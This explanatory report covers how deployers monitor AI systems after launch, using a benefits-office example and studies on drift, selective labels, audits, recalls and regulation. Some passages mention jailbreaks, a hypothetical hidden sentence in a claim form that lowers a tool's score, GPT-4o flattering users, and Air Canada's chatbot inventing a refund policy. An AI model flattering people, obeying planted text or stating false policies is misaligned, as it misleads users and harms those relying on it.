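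An attested connection does not by itself give the office a record it can show a claimant a year later. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt for each answer that ties the model's identity to hashes of the input and output. With such receipts, the office could prove which model scored a claim on 3 March. The proposal is one author's draft and not yet a standard.

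### The case for letting vendors change things

Silent changes cause trouble for deployers, but vendors also have to change their systems to fix faults. The faults of August 2025 ended because Anthropic changed its routing, settings and code, and GPT-4o stopped flattering people because OpenAI replaced the model again. A customer with a frozen copy of either faulty system would have kept the fault. Vendors also update models when someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the safeguards, and an old version remains vulnerable to it.

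Freezing a model version can also preserve a higher error rate. GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors after its October update than before it, but still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. An office that tested the August model and refused all later versions would have received more factual errors than one that accepted both updates without testing them.

Vendors can also reasonably object to announcing every change. If each of gpt-4.1's 223 identifiers had come with a notice, customers would have received more than three a day and soon stopped reading them. The definition of referential stability counts only "materially different" configurations but leaves open who decides what is material, as does a contract clause that requires notice of material changes. A vendor may sincerely think a change is too small to mention, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

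How long a vendor should wait before making a change depends on what the change is for. Suppose someone discovers that a sentence hidden in a claim form makes the benefits office's tool give the claim a low score. If the contract required thirty working days' notice of every change, the tool would process 60,000 more claims before the vendor could fix the flaw. The office would be better off if the vendor fixed it at once and told the office the same day. An update meant to make letters shorter is not so urgent, so the vendor could offer it under a new version number and keep the old version running for a month while the office tries the new one on a fixed set of its own cases.

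## Why errors stay unseen after deployment

A system can get worse even if its vendor changes nothing, because the cases it handles may change. The deployer may not notice this from its own records. Counting errors requires comparing each output with the right answer, and everyday records often lack that answer or contain a misleading one.

### Answers that arrive late or never

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One predicted which patients would need intensive care, and staff knew within about three days whether it had been right. Another helped to diagnose outpatients, whose confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. If that tool had begun to fail on 1 March, the organisation might not have had all the confirmed diagnoses for the first week until the end of April. Lenders may wait years to learn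 whether a borrower repays, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

Organisations never find out whether some decisions were correct. When the benefits office's tool wrongly approves a claim, the payment looks like any other in the records, so a report based on those records would count it as a success.

### Outcomes known only for accepted cases

An employer finds out how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the true outcome of a case.

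Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants and the employer hires the 200 it recommends. If 180 of them do well, the tool will appear from staff records to be right 90 per cent of the time. But if 300 of the 800 rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool was right about only 180 of the people it recommended and 500 of those it rejected, or 68 per cent of all applicants. The employer can't learn this from its staff records, because they don't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

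*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a judge who detains a defendant cannot find out whether that person would have returned to court. It also cites research on credit models, in which tests on approved applicants gave a false picture of accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing groups only among accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected.

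Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing information by comparing decision-makers, a method mentioned in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour after release is evidence of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. An employer that replaces a dozen recruiters with one tool and one threshold loses the differences between decision-makers that this method relies on.

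In medicine, verification bias arises when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites research showing that this bias can substantially distort estimates of a model's performance. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a tool flags 60 of them. Doctors test 90 per cent of the flagged patients and 10 per cent of the others, so they confirm the disease in 54 flagged patients and four unflagged ones. In the hospital's records, the tool caught 54 of 58 known cases, or 93 per cent, but its true sensitivity is 60 per cent.

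### Predictions that change the outcome

A correct warning can look wrong in the records when staff act on it and prevent the harm. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses respond and prevent half of these cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate. The tool's recorded positive predictive value is then 20 per cent instead of 40, and it falls further as nurses prevent more cases. If the vendor retrains the model on those records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made them less valid over time.

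A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If a tool forecasts that an unconscious patient will not recover and doctors withdraw life support, the patient's death appears to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* studies this kind of prognosis and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to patients when nobody could observe whether they would recover. These estimates are imperfect, but excluding these patients would bias the result. Shin's *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that van Amsterdam and colleagues have shown that even accurate models can produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

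Both problems can occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the decision-maker accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone accepted succeeds. The record then contains no failures, regardless of how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Harm that people cannot trace to a system

The documented failures of hospital AI listed in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) include the health-care tool that ranked patients by expected cost. A Black patient whom it ranked too low got no refusal letter and had no obvious way to know that a score existed. Researchers found the fault by comparing tens of thousands of people, which no single patient could have done.

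Conteh and colleagues also describe California laws that add disclosure duties for medical AI. Disclosure helps a person who receives a decision and wants to question it, but it does less for someone who was never considered for a programme.

Staff can miss an omission for a similar reason. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung that threatens the heart. When asked for all significant findings, four language models nearly always mentioned the danger. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in 8 per cent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent. A hospital that graded only what these models wrote about nodules would have found nothing wrong. The scenarios came from templates, and the models are no longer the newest. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate model given an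 open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding.

### Two forms of drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by a change in the mix of cases it receives or in how those cases relate to outcomes. If x is the information the system receives and y is the true outcome, the first is a change in the probability distribution P(x) and the second is a change in P(y | x). Either can happen without the other.

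At the benefits office, the mix of claims changes if a factory closes and many former employees apply after starting small businesses, a group that was rare in the training data. The link between a claim's details and its validity changes if the government raises the savings limit from £16,000 to £20,000 in April. The same claim from someone with £17,000 in savings would be invalid in March but valid in April.

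A change in the mix often changes the base rate too. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients. The score estimates their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. The researchers applied the original formula to each year's records from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10 per cent of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, adding an estimated 18,288 false alarms.

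Most of this comes from the fall in the base rate from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. With the 2016 sensitivity and specificity, the lower base rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 15 per cent. Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the predictive value had already fallen to 15.7 per cent for scores from December 2019. The 90 days that followed ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to affect US hospitals, so something else probably contributed.

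Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, experienced the other form of drift. Its model used 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients would be admitted to hospital within a year. In March 2023 a laboratory test kit changed, and over the next 18 months the readings for LDH, an enzyme in the blood, moved away from those in the training data, so the same reading no longer meant the same thing about a patient. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit detected the shift without waiting a year for the outcomes because it monitored the model's inputs.

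### A good ranking with the wrong probabilities

Kopanitsa followed four systems that nobody had altered, and all of them got worse to some degree. He measured both AUROC and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20 per cent risk each, about 20 of them will have the event. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

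| What the system predicts or supports | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

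A hospital tracking only AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first two systems for six months. Their risk estimates were already inaccurate, so too many or too few patients could have crossed the alert threshold. The diagnostic tool ranked patients almost as well at the end as at the start.

The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. A hospital can spot missing and late inputs without waiting for patient outcomes. Kopanitsa studied one organisation and could not establish causes. He also excluded any system that was retrained, so the results show what can happen when nobody maintains a model.

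*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows how far the two kinds of accuracy can diverge. Researchers trained a model on emergency patient data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years without retraining. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in its forecast of the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital could have kept using the model to rank patients while its bed planning suffered.

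### Systems that stayed accurate

Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a widely quoted finding by Vela and colleagues that 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but warns that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will. The veterans' score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. A Hong Kong study tested models that were not in clinical use. One trained on intensive care records from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 records (*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*).

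The best example from a deployed product is a tool from Google and its sister company Verily that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It has screened more than 600,000 people in India. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues drew random samples roughly every quarter from 2019 to 2023 and had specialists grade 4,537 images. For severe disease, the tool had a sensitivity of 97.0 per cent and a specificity of 96.4 per cent. Its accuracy was similar to that in earlier studies. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but still referred those patients to a doctor.

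The study is good evidence that the tool worked, although several of the researchers were employed by the vendors and the sample left out images the graders could not agree on. It is weaker evidence that accuracy never dipped, because the sample contained only 146 severe cases, about eight per quarter, and a bad few months could easily have gone unnoticed. The tool referred all 146, but by the rule of three its true miss rate for severe cases could still have been about 2 per cent.

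### How many claims the office has to check

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating monitoring as a statistical test that compares two periods. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its tool's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 85 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of checked claims it needs in each period is roughly

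n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen 5 and 80 per cent. Here that gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 682

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the office should plan to check about 690 randomly chosen claims from before the suspected change and 690 from after it. At forty claims a day, one caseworker would need about 17 days for each set. If the office checked only 100 claims per period, it would miss the fall about four times out of five.

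Smaller drops take many more claims to detect. Detecting a drop to 80 per cent takes about 200 claims per period, while detecting a drop to 88 per cent takes about 3,800.

Overall accuracy is also easier to measure than sensitivity. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 85 per cent, the office needs about 690 wrong claims in each period. Only one claim in twenty is wrong, so a random sample would need 13,800 claims, which would take one caseworker 345 days to check. The office can reduce this work by using the flagged claims that caseworkers check anyway, but it still has to find the rare wrong claims among those the tool passed.

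### How a small group can be missed for months

Suppose 3 per cent of claims, or 60 a day, come from self-employed people, and the tool's accuracy for them falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 89.4 per cent. To detect that drop from the overall figure, the office would have to check about 40,000 claims in each period, as many as it receives in a month.

If the office checks 690 random claims a month, about 21 of them come from self-employed people. The office needs about 60 such claims from each period to detect a fall this large, so detection takes three months even if somebody counts the group separately. In that time, the tool makes about 720 extra mistakes on claims from self-employed people.

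The office could instead check all the self-employed claims from a single day, which would be enough for the later period. But it would have to suspect that group already. If it tested twenty groups at the 5 per cent level, it would expect an average of one false alarm per round even if the tool had not changed.

### Complaints, uptime and satisfied users

Many organisations rely on complaints to find out about errors. At the benefits office, complaints would mostly come from people whose valid claims the tool had delayed. A claimant who receives too much money has little reason to object, so if the tool missed 40 wrong claims a day instead of 10, complaints might not rise. People who lose money don't always complain either. For example, very few patients appealed against UnitedHealth's denials.

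Professionals under-report problems as well. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues that incident reports are unlikely to be enough to catch errors in medical AI, because reporting rates for devices are typically low. If software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals also lose the audits that check radiologists' reports for discrepancies.

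Uptime shows whether software runs, not whether its answers are right. The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 in-house radiology tools that run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, distinguish technical failures, such as a computer running out of memory, from cases where the program finishes normally but marks the wrong part of an image. Automatic alerts catch the technical failures, but the clinic needs a person to look at the output to catch the others.

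Usage figures did help clinic staff discover that scans were no longer reaching two tools, whose weekly runs had fallen to zero. For one tool, the cause was a change in how the scanner described its images. But high usage can mislead. A sudden rise in activity on another tool came from one new user clicking on results they did not need.

User satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, because people can like a system for other reasons. Early testers of one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, may have liked it for its flattery.

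### Recalls of approved devices

The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. Nearly all such devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which does not require a prospective test on patients.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls. About 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer and other characteristics.

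Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hurried launches. Another possibility is that these companies' products have more users, who find more faults.

A follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Half of these recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, and a quarter took about three years or longer. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no report in either the FDA's adverse event database or safety notices from 18 European countries. Their search may have missed reports filed under other names, but a hospital that monitored only these sources could have had no warning about half of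 the recalled devices.

The link between missing clinical evidence and recalls was less certain in this study. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device with no reported safety problems was 4.9 per cent without a clinical performance study and 3.7 per cent with one, and both estimates had wide margins of error.

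Neither study measures how often AI devices make mistakes. A recall happens only after someone notices a fault and the manufacturer acts on it, so a device with few recalls may be safe or poorly monitored. Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that manufacturers fixed with a software update and did not label as a recall.

### The FDA's consultations

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked hospitals, manufacturers and others how they measure performance in real use, what prompts them to evaluate a device further, and how they respond when its performance declines. The request, which was open for comment until 1 December 2025, was not guidance and imposed no duties.

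In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its most consequential question, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is whether the agency should sometimes accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Such monitoring might include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of outputs. The FDA also asked how to divide the work between manufacturers, hospitals and others, and how manufacturers should detect changes in models they rent from another company.

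There is a good case for this exchange, because no test before launch can cover every question people might put to a generative system. But it protects patients only if the monitoring can find errors. Many US hospitals do not report monitoring most of their models, and a hospital that reviews 50 outputs a quarter will detect only the largest falls in accuracy.

The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is also not guidance, and it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include draft guidance on generative AI. The FDA also aims to finalise its January 2025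 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

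## Checks that give a deployer evidence of control

A deployer may wait a long time for errors to turn up in its everyday records. It can get evidence sooner by testing the system on cases with known answers, or by having staff work without it. Most of these checks need little technical skill, but they take staff time, and one or two take a lot.

### A register and a fixed test set

A deployer needs a register of its AI systems to be able to say which system is running. The entry for the benefits office's scoring tool would name the vendor and the person who can switch the tool off. It would also list the model version, instructions, threshold and connected data, as far as the office knows them, with the date of every known change. The office can test the register by trying to reconstruct how the tool scored a claim from three months ago. Keeping the register current might take a day a month,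 mostly spent asking the vendor questions.

A register leaves out any change that nobody reported. To find unreported changes, the office can build a fixed test set of old claims with settled answers and run it through the tool every week. Suppose it chooses 200 wrong claims and 200 sound ones, and two caseworkers judge each claim separately. Those 800 readings would take one person 20 days, but each later run takes about an hour. The tool gives identical claims identical scores, so if the office has also frozen the payment records attached to the test claims, a single changed score proves that some layer has changed. A system that writes text varies its answers even when the input is the same, so the office would have to compare many answers.

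The set also helps show whether a change did harm. Suppose the tool now passes 10 wrong claims that it used to flag, and flags none that it used to miss. If each changed result were equally likely to be better or worse, the chance of all 10 being worse would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. With fresh random samples, the office would need several times as many wrong claims to detect the same fall in sensitivity.

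The office should include altered copies of some test claims. Bielick and colleagues cite experiments in which leading medical models still gave correct answers after researchers removed critical information, yet failed after minor changes in wording. The office could send one claim three times: once complete, once without the payslip, and once with the claimant's explanation reworded. If the payslip ought to decide the case but removing it doesn't change the score, the tool is probably not using it.

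A fixed set goes out of date when a rule change, such as a higher savings limit, makes some of the stored answers wrong. It can't reveal drift in the incoming claims, because its own claims never change, but this makes it useful for finding the cause of a problem. If accuracy falls on new claims but not on the fixed set, the incoming claims have probably changed. If it falls on both, the office should call the vendor. The office should keep the answers to itself, since a vendor that had them could tune the tool to do well on those 400 claims.

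### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the deployer runs the system on live cases but hides its outputs from staff. Researchers ran version 1 of Epic's sepsis model this way at four health systems. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they cannot affect the outcomes used to judge them.

The best time for the benefits office to measure the tool's sensitivity, the share of wrong claims it flags, was before it moved forty-three caseworkers to other work. Caseworkers were still reading every claim, so the office would have had their decisions on the claims the tool passed as well as those it flagged. Ten working days of claims include about 1,000 wrong ones, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90 per cent to within about two percentage points.

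The caseworkers sometimes make mistakes. If they catch 80 of the day's 100 wrong claims and the tool flags 18 of the other 20, those 18 will appear in the records as false alarms. Someone senior therefore has to reread claims where the tool's result differs from the caseworkers', a little over 200 a day in this example. Rereading a random quarter of them for ten days would take about 13 caseworker-days. The delay is a larger burden, because it keeps forty-three people in their old jobs for another two weeks, or 430 caseworker-days.

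A silent trial can't show what staff will do with a tool's output, because they don't see it. A tool that performs well in the trial may still mislead staff once they can see its scores, so the deployer has to check staff decisions separately.

### Choosing a threshold locally

Once the office knows which of the trial's claims were wrong, it can validate the tool locally by counting how many of them the tool would have caught and missed at different thresholds. The figures below are for a typical day.

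| Flag claims scoring above | Wrong claims caught, of 100 | Claims flagged | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 78 | 160 | 4 |
| 60 | 90 | 280 | 7 |
| 45 | 96 | 520 | 13 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 would catch six more wrong claims a day and require six more caseworkers, so each extra catch takes one caseworker-day. If that day costs $300 and the average wrong claim costs $400, the office saves $100 per extra catch. But another 234 people with sound claims would wait for their money each day. The vendor cannot choose the threshold for the office, because the right choice depends on local wages and on how much harm a delay does. The office also cannot rely on another customer's threshold, as the sepsis model showed.

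If the office picks the threshold that performs best on a set of claims and then reports the accuracy on those same claims, the figure will overstate the tool's accuracy. The office can avoid this by choosing the threshold on the first week's claims and measuring accuracy on the second week's.

The validation result can also become outdated. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable at one year. That suggests repeating the validation at least yearly, and sooner if results on the fixed test set change.

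### Random samples and planted errors

The office has to keep reading some of the claims that the tool passes in order to notice failures between validations. A computer should pick these claims at random, and the caseworker should decide each one before seeing its score. Checking 100 claims a day takes two and a half caseworkers. Samples of this kind provided the evidence that the retinal screening tool in India worked.

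A sample measures the tool, but the office also needs to know whether its reviewers notice mistakes, which it can test by planting some. A supervisor takes correct drafts of the decision letters and introduces faults such as a wrong income or a missing deduction. She adds five a day to the reviewers' queue for twenty days, and the software keeps these letters from being sent even if a reviewer approves them. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same method.

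Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of the 100 planted errors. The standard error of that share is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

and the true catch rate probably lies within two standard errors, so between roughly 30 and 50 per cent. This makes the override rate informative. Reviewers at the office reject 16 letters a day. If they catch between 30 and 50 per cent of errors and never reject a correct letter, there are between 32 and 53 wrong letters a day, and between 16 and 37 of them go out.

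Writing 100 faulty letters at ten minutes each takes just under three days. The method depends on how closely the faults resemble real ones, so the supervisor should copy mistakes that earlier checks have found. She should also plant only a few each day, because a queue full of errors would make the reviewers more careful than usual.

The results are too imprecise to judge individual reviewers. If three reviewers share the letters, each sees about 33 planted errors, and one who catches 13 could have a true catch rate from 25 to 56 per cent. Using the test to discipline people would also encourage them to warn each other. In a hospital, a false result in a current patient's record could hurt somebody, so errors should be planted only in copies of closed cases.

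### A day without the tool

A stop drill tests whether a deployer can halt a system and manage without it. The benefits office would record when the tool scores its last claim, when caseworkers decide the first claim by hand, and how many claims are still waiting that evening. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of takeover a handover. It is the least demanding of the three ways they think oversight can reduce harm, but it still requires people who understand the situation well enough to take control safely.

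A drill can reveal obstacles that are hard to find by reviewing documents. The case files may open only through the vendor's product, or a dozen of the forty-three former caseworkers may have left. Some of those who remain may be out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have been, so the office should check both the speed and the quality of the manual decisions.

The drill takes forty-three people away from their other duties for a day. If the office runs the day's claims through the tool afterwards, without acting on the scores, the drill also serves as a one-day silent trial. If the tool flags 90 of the day's 100 wrong claims, its true sensitivity is probably between about 83 and 94 per cent. Reading 100 passed claims a day for a month takes 50 caseworker-days and gives almost the same range. The monthly sample covers twenty different days, but it does not show whether the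 office can work without the tool.

An announced drill on a quiet day shows how a shutdown would go under the best conditions. An office that cannot spare forty-three people could switch the tool off for housing claims only, which would test the procedure but not whether enough staff are available for a full shutdown. Judging by ISACA's survey, even a small drill would put the office ahead of most organisations.

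### What the checks would cost the benefits office

The office should begin with the register and the fixed test set, because an error rate is of little use if nobody knows which version it belongs to. The first drill then gives the office a sensitivity figure and the data to choose a threshold. After that, daily samples and planted errors show whether anything is getting worse.

| Check | How often | Caseworker-days in the first year |
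|---|---|---|
| Register of systems and versions | Updated monthly | 15 |
| Fixed set of 400 claims | Built once, run weekly | 28 |
| Stop drill with silent scoring | Twice | 97 |
| Sample of 100 passed claims | Daily | 600 |
| 100 planted errors in letters | Four times | 11 |

The checks take 751 caseworker-days in total, or about three full-time staff, which is 7 per cent of the forty-three people the tool freed for other work. At $300 a day they cost about $225,000, more than the $200,000 licence. If the tool deteriorates as in the earlier example and loses the office an extra $12,000 a day, finding the problem 19 working days sooner would cover the cost of the checks.

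The daily sample accounts for four-fifths of the cost. An office that reviewed its results weekly would probably notice that deterioration after about five working days if it sampled 100 claims a day, and after twelve or thirteen if it sampled 40. The smaller sample saves $108,000 a year in wages but costs about $90,000 each time the tool deteriorates this badly, so it is cheaper unless that happens more than about once a year. The calculation leaves out harm to claimants, which would favour the larger sample.

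### Organisations that cannot afford the checks

A small hospital may have too few patients as well as too little money. If it treats 1,000 people a year and 4 per cent develop sepsis, it needs two and a half years to collect 100 cases. Ten similar hospitals together could collect them in three months.

Bielick and colleagues suggest this kind of pooling for rare conditions. They also suggest relying on regional or national tests, with a written statement of the remaining uncertainty, or using the system only for common conditions on which others have tested it well. Pooled results, like pooled bias audits, can hide a hospital where the tool fails, so a network should report each hospital's figures even when they are imprecise.

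They also question whether hospitals without the resources to evaluate AI safely should use it at all. That doubt is reasonable for a tool that could do serious harm unnoticed, but applying it to every tool would deny useful ones to the hospitals with the fewest specialists. A rural clinic with no eye doctor might do better with a retinal screening tool that others have tested thoroughly than with no screening.

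Shared testing needs funding. Bielick and colleagues want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation and governments to fund public testing infrastructure. Vendor-funded testing can produce good evidence, as it did for the retinal tool in India, but a vendor that chooses the tester also has some influence over the result. A levy could instead fund the testing, and a body that the vendor does not control could choose the tester and publish the result. If twenty hospitals each pay $150,000 a year for a sepsis tool, a levy of 2 per cent raises $60,000, the price of the thorough check in the earlier example. Public funding would also be easy to justify, since patients, their families and insurers bore most of the loss in that example. Each hospital would still have to choose its own threshold and rehearse its own fallback.

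### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Law can make checks worthwhile for an organisation by making it bear more of the harm from faults it could have found. The EU AI Act places duties on deployers of high-risk systems, a category that covers many tools used in education, credit scoring and public services. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

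These duties cover parts of three of the four abilities, but Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to measure the error rate on its own cases or to rehearse suspending the system. A deployer could comply with much of the article and still not know how often its system is wrong.

Vendors have a matching duty to make oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, remain aware of automation bias, and stop the system "in a safe state". A lift can simply stand still, but if a benefits system stops, families go without money, so the benefits office would have to decide in advance which payments continue during a stop.

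Most of this is binding law that does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for standalone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
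| High-risk rules for existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The literacy duty now requires deployers to support their staff's learning, but not to guarantee any particular level of literacy. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but in practice each country must set up its authority before enforcement can begin there.

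A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have a 2030 deadline regardless. A private employer using hosted software could therefore acquire new legal duties because of a change that its vendor never announced. Rerunning a fixed test set could show the employer that something had changed, but not whether the change was legally significant.

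Existing EU data protection law may matter sooner. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a ruling by the EU's highest court about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person has the formal power to decide otherwise. The law restricts such decisions, with exceptions. An organisation that relies on human review to avoid those restrictions therefore has a reason to check how often its reviewers depart from the score.

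### Who answers for a bought-in tool

In 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The case matters mainly because the tribunal rejected that argument so completely. The decision bound the two parties, but a small-claims tribunal does not set precedent for other courts, and the sum was only about C$800. A company might pay many such claims before they cost more than testing the chatbot.

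New Zealand's Commerce Commission published guidance on 18 November 2026 that also covers purchased tools. A business remains accountable for what its AI tells customers, even when an outside provider supplied the tool, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The guidance explains two binding laws, the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act, and creates no new ones. A business that misleads customers can be fined up to NZ$600,000 for each breach. The Commission recommends that businesses know where they use AI, test customer-facing tools regularly and keep records that support their claims. British guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, likewise makes a business responsible for an agent that someone else designed or provides. Fines under the consumer law it covers can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

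A US lawsuit is testing how much responsibility falls on the vendor. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other applicants allege that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims against Workday under California law proceed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination. In July the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on a related federal age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

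On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to reject a class action that could cover millions of applicants and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that she plans a hearing on the class action in March and has not yet ruled on the group.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that nobody has shown its tools evaluated most of the applications. If this argument succeeds, rejected applicants may bring claims against the employers instead. An employer would then need to know which features it had switched on, when, and whether they scored a particular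 person. Those facts belong in a register, which would be just as useful if the vendor lost.

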